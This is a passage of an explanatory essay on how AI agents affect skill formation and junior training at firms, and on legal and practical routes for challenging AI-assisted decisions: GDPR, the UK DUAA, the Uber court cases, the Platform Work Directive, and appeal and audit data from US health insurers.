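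Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model how AI help that is useful today can reduce output later. In their basic model, skill, effort and AI help add up, and a worker makes just enough effort to bring the total up to the level that suits her. Suppose that level is 10 and a novice has a skill of 4. If the AI contributes 2, she makes an effort of 4. If it contributes 5, she makes an effort of 1. The total is 10 either way, but she learns through effort, so the better AI makes her less likely to become an expert with a skill of 12, who would reach a total of 17 with the AI's 5 and no effort. The result depends on how strongly effort builds skill and on workers not thinking ahead about their skills.

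### Who pays to train a beginner

A firm that still decides to train beginners properly may not recover the cost. The economist Gary Becker observed that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that many firms got around this by giving juniors work that earned the firm money while they learned. A law firm, for example, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

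Suppose the wholesaler pays a junior clerk 30,000 dollars in her first year, and colleagues spend another 6,000 dollars' worth of time teaching her. Before the agent arrived, she did routine invoice work worth 34,000 dollars, so training her cost the firm 2,000. The agent now does most of that work, and her remaining work is worth 20,000 dollars, so the cost rises to 16,000. If a trained clerk is worth 8,000 dollars a year more than she is paid, the firm used to recover its costs three months after her training ended, but now she has to stay for two years after training for the firm to recover them.

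*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines when such a bargain survives. The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI. If it is lower, the expert has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career unviable.

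A simple version of the bargain shows where this number comes from. It uses two assumptions that Kellogg Insight (2026) describes: an apprentice has no money to pay for training and cannot simply promise to pay later. She therefore pays by working without a wage for T years. The expert has to teach her slowly, because she will leave as soon as her knowledge is worth more elsewhere than finishing the training is. If a graduate produces X a year and both sides discount future income at a rate r, then after t years the apprentice can know at most enough to produce

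X·e^(–r(T – t)).

The expert's profit is the apprentice's total output, discounted to the first day. This equals T·e^(–rT)·X, which is largest when the apprenticeship lasts T = 1/r. With that length, the apprentice produces X/e, or 37 per cent of a graduate's output, on her first day. The bargain is unaffected by an AI that can do only work worth less than this, but a more capable AI makes her early work worthless.

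Suppose a trained worker produces 90,000 dollars a year and a novice who is only slightly better than the AI produces 30,000. The ratio is 3, so the bargain is safe. If a better AI raises the novice's output to 45,000, the ratio falls to 2, but if it also raises the trained worker's output to 130,000, the ratio is 2.9. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight as a race between the two effects. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the apprenticeship in the simple version of the model lasts ten years, so it suits future law partners better than accounts clerks.

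Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models the effect on a whole economy when experts replace novices with machines. In the model, novices accept lower pay for routine work because they learn from experts on the job. An expert deciding whether to automate that work considers the saving but not the full value of what the novice would have learned, and the novice has no savings to fund a better offer. Experts therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for the economy. Fahn and colleagues cite work by Bárány and Koren (2026) on a related danger, that AI shrinks teams and leaves juniors fewer opportunities to learn.

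As a rough illustration, Ide calculates that automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in American output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent would lower it by about 0.35 points. In the second case, slower growth would cancel a one-off productivity gain of 7 per cent from AI within 20 years. The calculation is not a forecast, because it leaves out any new ideas that AI helps people find and assumes that every entry-level task teaches something useful.

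### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Some data suggest that firms have already cut back on beginners. Ide cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of early-career workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent since generative AI arrived, while employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or rose. Lichtinger and Maasoum found a similar pattern.

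Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the post-pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time, especially in software. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation rules out causes that affect both equally. But a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts beginners most whether or not it uses AI.

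Fahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found only modest effects of AI chatbots on the overall labour market. Both findings can be right, because a sharp fall among young people in a few occupations barely changes the average across all workers. Neither finding shows whether the juniors whom firms still hire are learning less.

### Practice without the agent

The most common proposal is to have people regularly work without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period each shift. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that firms should require such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors. None of these sources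 measures how much practice people need or how well it works.

The practice would cost the wholesaler little. If processing an invoice by hand takes 15 minutes, two reviewers who each do this for four hours a month would process 32 invoices in total, at a cost of 320 dollars. The 1,000 flagged invoices contain 140 errors, so each percentage point of the reviewers' catch rate is worth 700 dollars a month. The practice pays for itself if it keeps the catch rate half a point higher than it would otherwise be. If the catch rate fell by a fifth, as detection did in Poland, the firm would lose more than 12,000 dollars a month.

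The agent could process the same 32 invoices separately. The reviewer would then compare its results with her own, which would give her the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential and teach her where the agent goes wrong. The firm should lock the agent's answers until she has finished, because asking people not to look may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

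Reviewers could also practise during ordinary work by writing down their own judgement before they see the agent's. If this adds a minute to each flagged invoice, it costs 667 dollars a month, so the wholesaler might do it for only a quarter of them. It is less clear that this preserves skill than that it helps avoid bias. The two programmers with the highest quiz scores had the AI write the code first and worked to understand it afterwards, so preserving skill may depend on thinking the work through, whether before or after seeing the AI's answer.

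Simulated failures can prepare reviewers for problems they rarely see in ordinary work. The wholesaler could give them 30 old invoices on which the agent read the wrong column and ask them to work out what the errors have in common. Simulations can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for finding faults instead of a fixed response to each. Bainbridge also warned against making the real system fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. For the same reason, a firm that plants errors among real cases should tell reviewers that it does so and later tell them which errors it planted.

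None of this trains anyone the firm has not hired. A paid apprenticeship would give a junior clerk real invoices to process, with an experienced colleague to correct her, even though the agent could do the work more cheaply. In the earlier example, the firm would need an extra 14,000 dollars per clerk to be as well off as before it adopted the agent. Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring and training, or taxes on the automation of entry-level work, because part of the benefit of training goes to the clerk and her later employers. Without a subsidy, the wholesaler has more reason to train clerks who are likely to stay, or to train only as many as it needs to replace retiring reviewers.

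### Skills that a firm can let go

Some skills are not worth the effort of maintaining. Accounting software freed accountants from doing sums by hand, and few firms regret it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a useful shift away from memorising facts and towards checking AI output. It distinguishes this shift from deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose abilities, and "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to acquire them. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact commands will matter less as AI tools spread.

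The wholesaler could let its reviewers forget how to type invoices quickly, because that speed would help little even if the agent broke down. At 15 minutes each, a day's 500 invoices would take 16 people a full working day. During an outage, the firm would do better to pay the urgent ones by hand and let the rest wait. It still needs reviewers who know when a supplier may charge for a part delivery, because without that knowledge they cannot recognise a wrong charge.

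Practice also becomes less valuable as the agent improves. If the flagged invoices contained 14 errors a month instead of 140, raising the catch rate by one percentage point would be worth only 70 dollars, and the two half-days of practice would have to raise it by nearly 5 points to pay for themselves.

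## How decisions made with AI can be challenged

A supplier delivers 40 chairs on Monday and another 40 on Thursday, with an invoice for each. The wholesaler's agent rejects the second invoice as a duplicate. Even careful reviewers will miss some mistakes like this, because the supplier has information that they and the agent lack, in this case that there were two deliveries. Several things have to go right for the supplier to be paid for the second one.

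| Step | What the supplier needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that the firm rejected the invoice and that software was involved | The invoice simply goes unpaid |
| Reasons | "Same amount and order number as last Monday's invoice" | "Does not meet our requirements" |
| Objection | An address that somebody reads, and a way to send the delivery note | A chatbot refers the supplier back to the agent |
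| New reviewer | A person who did not make the first decision, sees all the documents and can release the money | The clerk who confirmed the rejection looks at the same screen again |
| Deadline | An answer early enough to be useful | The supplier has to borrow to pay its staff |
| Remedy | Payment, with compensation for the delay | The firm apologises and pays a month later |
| Correction | A change to how the agent recognises duplicates, and a search for earlier cases | The agent rejects the next split delivery too |

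If each of the seven steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, fewer than half of all challenges get through them all. Correction is the easiest step to forget, because a supplier who has been paid has little reason to ask what happened to anyone else.

The new reviewer matters because people tend to defend positions they have already taken, as Tetlock and colleagues found in their experiment on accountability. At the wholesaler, someone in purchasing could decide disputes about invoices that accounts payable rejected.

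### Customers

Most legal rights to challenge automated decisions belong to people, so a supplier that is a company has to rely on its contract. But suppose the wholesaler also uses an agent to decide which small traders may pay 30 days after delivery, and the agent refuses a self-employed caterer. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would probably apply. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

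In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after receiving a poor credit score. SCHUFA, the German agency that calculated the score, argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score, even though the bank could not explain it. If the wholesaler buys a score from an outside company and nearly always follows it, the caterer may have rights against that company as well.

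In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

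A sentence such as "With 12 months of accounts instead of five, you would have qualified" would let the caterer send the missing accounts or point out that she had already sent them.

### Job applicants

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Firms may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

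The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, explains the four safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM). A firm must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it, let them obtain human intervention and let them contest it. The firm has a month to act on a request and can take two more months if the request is complex. That may suit the caterer, but a rejected job applicant could easily win her case after somebody else has started the job. For an appeal to be useful, the employer has to answer it before filling the vacancy.

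*Humans in the Lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two legal roles. Review before a decision can mean that the decision isn't "solely automated", in which case these safeguards don't apply, while review afterwards is one of the safeguards. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer before the decision should be trained, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome, and much the same applies to review afterwards. Spot checks don't meet the requirements for either kind of review, because they leave some decisions without any human involvement and an applicant can't ask for one.

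Employers often misjudge whether their AI tools make decisions or only support them. The ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but in practice they were letting the tools decide. The ICO's own *Recruitment rewired* is a little more cautious. It concludes that "many" employers are "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

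Suppose 1,000 people apply to the wholesaler for a job. An agent ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications. She feels that she is making the decision, but she decides only on those 50 because the agent alone has rejected the other 950.

Under these rules, applicants have no right to a second opinion if a recruiter rejected them after real thought, even if she relied heavily on a bad ranking. The EU's AI Act will partly fill this gap. Article 26 will require firms to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, including one that a person made. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect on recruitment before December 2027.

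Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's privacy regulations. Businesses must notify people before using such a tool, explain on request how it reached its result and usually offer a way to opt out. They need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. They also need not offer one for hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate, so a job applicant may get an explanation but no opt-out or appeal. As in Britain, the rules don't apply if a person who understands the output analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Separate Californian employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated tools for four years, which gives applicants some evidence to use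 in a discrimination claim.

### Workers, and the review that Uber could not prove

The best-known court case on human review concerns four Uber drivers who lost access to the company's app over alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Its internal protocols required the team to consider other facts.

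In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of three of the four drivers were solely automated, according to the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was also no example or figure showing that the risk team had ever spoken to a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to make the block permanent. The court described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act", although a lower court had accepted them, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account, which made real human intervention plausible.

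The court ruled on the evidence it had, so the ruling does not prove that Uber's staff never thought about the cases. But a firm in Uber's position needs more than a written procedure. The wholesaler should be able to show what a reviewer looked at, whether she heard from the person affected and how often reviewers disagree with the software's result.

The drivers also wanted Uber to give reasons for its decisions. Uber objected that explaining its fraud checks would help people get around them, but the court did not accept this as grounds for refusing all information. WageIndicator reports that in a companion case on the same day, the court held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge the decision. The remedy was slow, and six months later a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for not complying, plus 4,000 for each further day,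 according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

Some decisions are too small or too hidden for one worker to challenge. A Dutch class action against Uber, summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, concerns software that sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. The foundation bringing the case alleges that this breaches Article 22. Its economists preliminarily estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. These are one side's figures, but individual appeals would be a poor remedy for the alleged losses, because a driver who never learns what the software might have offered has no refusal to appeal against.

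The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through such apps. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New EU Platform Work Directive Impacts Freelancers and Gig Economy* explains that they can challenge automated decisions and demand human review of severe ones such as termination. Under the directive's text, a person must make any decision to end or suspend someone's account. The platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Few laws deal with the last row of the table as directly as the directive, which also requires the platform to take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

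Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so a driver in Amsterdam or Berlin still depends mainly on the GDPR.

In ordinary firms, how a decision can be challenged depends largely on whether a manager really made it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision is solely automated if software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets her pay for each shift. It is not solely automated if software records that an employee has often been late and the HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. AI agents make the line harder to draw because they take many small decisions in a row. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection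 Law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO advised firms to assess the whole workflow, since one human input in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. A manager at the wholesaler who approves the weekly rota may not know that an agent has already given some of her staff fewer hours because it scored them as unreliable.

Britain's regulator still has to finish its guidance and prepare a statutory code of practice. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

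### When staff disagree with the AI

Staff can also object to decisions that affect somebody else. A reviewer already has the power to hold a doubtful payment. The harder cases arise when her manager tells her to release it anyway, or when a clerk with no approval rights notices that the agent keeps rejecting good invoices.

The wholesaler could let anyone who has to approve, enter or explain a decision object to it. The objection would normally go to the agent's owner, who can change the agent. But the owner may have persuaded the board to buy the agent, so staff also need to be able to take objections to someone with no stake in its success, such as an internal auditor. The payment should wait while the objection is considered, unless the delay would do more harm than a mistake. If the owner still wants to pay, she should approve the payment under her own name and record why, and a reviewer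 who refused to sign should not be made to.

Legal protection for such a refusal is patchy. Under the Platform Work Directive, staff who oversee automated systems must have the authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job, as the law firm CMS's *From gig to guarantee* notes. The AI Act will require firms to give the overseers of high-risk systems authority and support, but it has no equivalent ban on dismissal. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of certain laws, including data protection law. A reviewer who thinks the agent is overpaying a supplier is usually reporting a bad decision rather than a breach, so her protection depends on her employer's policy.

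There seem to be no good figures on how often staff formally object to an AI's recommendation or refuse to sign it off. Override rates don't measure this, because they leave out people who disagreed but approved anyway. Older research on workplaces without AI suggests there could be many such people. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85 per cent of the 40 employees interviewed recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The sample was small and a single occasion was enough to be counted, so the figure is a poor measure of how often people keep quiet.

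A firm that receives no objections therefore can't tell whether its staff agree with the agent or are afraid to object. The wholesaler could ask reviewers anonymously, every few months, whether they have recently approved something they believed was wrong. If five say yes and nobody has filed an objection, the procedure isn't working.

### Why appeal figures mislead

The success rate of appeals is not a reliable measure of how good the original decisions were, though firms often treat it as one. Suppose the wholesaler's agent refuses 1,000 traders credit in a year, 50 appeal and 40 win. The success rate is 80 per cent of those who appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be from 40 to 990, because any number of the 950 traders who did not appeal may also have been wrongly refused.

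Two firms can have identical appeal figures and very different error rates.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Share of wrongly refused traders who appeal | 40% | 8% |
| Share of rightly refused traders who appeal | 1.1% | 2% |
| Appeals won and lost | 40 and 10 | 40 and 10 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 60 | 460 |

Firm A might explain its refusals clearly, so that traders can see when it has made a mistake, while Firm B sends only a one-line rejection. If Firm B started explaining its refusals too, appeals against its decisions would rise sharply and it would look worse, even though it was correcting more errors.

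A low success rate is also hard to interpret. Appeals may fail because the first decisions were right, because reviewers defer to those decisions, or because people with good cases gave up. Giving clearer reasons for decisions could also lower the success rate by encouraging people with weak cases to appeal.

### Appeals against American health insurers

Some of the largest sets of data on appeals come from American health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get their approval before treatment. The figures below cover prior authorization requests under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public programme for older and disabled people. They also cover claims made after treatment under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, a government website.

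| Denials | Share appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims for in-network care, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |

The first row comes from the health research organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and includes decisions that insurers only partly reversed. The second comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The last is calculated from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

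Very few people appeal, and some don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, only 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Success rates vary for reasons that may be unrelated to the quality of the first decisions. KFF notes that a reversal can mean the insurer was wrong, or that the doctor's first request lacked a document.

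The reviewer's incentives may also matter. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent body. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in the HealthCare.gov market, where rejected appeals are not sent on automatically. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) cites the inspector general's suggestion that the prospect of outside review makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. That is plausible, but differences in patients and services across the three markets may also help explain the gap.

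None of these figures separates decisions made with AI from those made without it. The closest link to AI is naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the requests for nursing facilities. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on admissions and length of stay, but LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose money when insurers refuse requests. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal, compared with 95 per cent for all insurers together. These rates give little reason to blame the algorithm in particular, and are better evidence of how appeals work than of how often AI is wrong.

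### What a random audit adds

To find out how many denials are wrong, somebody has to check a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Coding experts reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from the first week of June 2019, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases.

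The audit found that 13 per cent of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved (Advisory Board, 2022). Appeals in the same year would have suggested a far higher error rate, because insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the denials that people appealed. But appeals apparently left at least ten of every 13 wrong denials in place, since insurers had reversed only about 3 per cent of the denials in the sample. The causes included human error, system errors and insurers' use of criteria that were not in Medicare's rules (HHS OIG, 2022).

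The insurers' trade association replied that auditors had objected to just 33 of 247 denials and that insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). With a sample that small, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 18 per cent. Even so, if 13 per cent of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were also wrong, insurers would have wrongly denied more than half a million requests.

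The wholesaler could audit 200 of the 950 credit refusals that nobody appealed. At half an hour each, this would cost 4,000 dollars. If 12 were wrong, the firm could estimate that about 57 of the 950 were wrong, and be fairly confident that the number was between 35 and 95. Adding the 40 successful appeals gives about 97 wrong refusals in 1,000, and appeals would have caught roughly two in five of them.

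The audit would pay for itself if it revealed a common cause. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the wholesaler 200 dollars in lost profit, and that in 8 of the 12 cases the agent treated a trader who had moved premises as a new business. That fault would account for about 38 of the 950 refusals, or 7,600 dollars a year. The firm could correct the fault and then search old applications for other traders affected by it.

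Audits are most useful where the affected person has no reason or no means to complain. People have little reason to appeal against a decision in their favour, so a supplier who was paid twice or a trader who was wrongly given credit may say nothing. People also cannot see patterns across cases. If an agent rejects older job applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones, each rejected applicant sees only their own result, but an auditor with enough cases can compare the groups.

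But an audit can miss what a complaint would reveal straight away. An auditor who reads the same file as the agent may mistake the second delivery of chairs for a duplicate too, because the evidence is in the supplier's warehouse. A sample of 200 out of 950 leaves out nearly four-fifths of the people with a wrong decision, who still need a way to appeal.

### What appeals cost

Appeals add to the review load. Reviewing the wholesaler's 50 appeals takes 25 hours and costs 1,000 dollars, and the 40 that succeed recover 8,000 dollars in profit. If the firm adds an appeal button to its refusals and traders use AI to write their appeals, the number might rise to 500, with 80 succeeding. Reviewing them would cost 10,000 dollars and recover 16,000. The firm would still be better off than with no appeals, but the extra 450 would cost 9,000 dollars to review and recover only 8,000. The button would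 still be well worth having for the 40 additional traders who get credit.

A quick first look would reduce the cost. If a reviewer spends 6 minutes on each appeal and finds that 350 of the 500 point to no error and add no evidence, only 150 need a full review, and the total falls to 5,000 dollars. This filter may favour people who write well. A form with the question "Which of these facts about your business is wrong?" would help a caterer who has a good case but has never written an appeal. Charging a fee would also reduce the number of appeals, but it would deter poor traders with strong cases as well as people with weak ones.

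Some people will appeal because it works, whether or not the decision was wrong. If the wholesaler gives in whenever a supplier complains twice, suppliers will learn to do so. People can also misuse detailed reasons, as Uber argued. A trader who has five months of accounts and learns that 12 are enough might invent the other seven. The firm can limit this by checking new evidence before it changes a decision, and by withholding details of its fraud checks while still telling people which facts counted against them.

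Delay usually harms the person or business appealing more than the firm. A wholesaler loses little if a disputed invoice waits three weeks, but a small supplier may be unable to pay its staff, and a driver whose account is closed has no income from the app until the platform decides. To reduce the harm, the firm could pay the undisputed part of an invoice at once, keep a worker on paid leave during the appeal unless there is a risk to safety, and deal first with cases where a late answer would be worthless.
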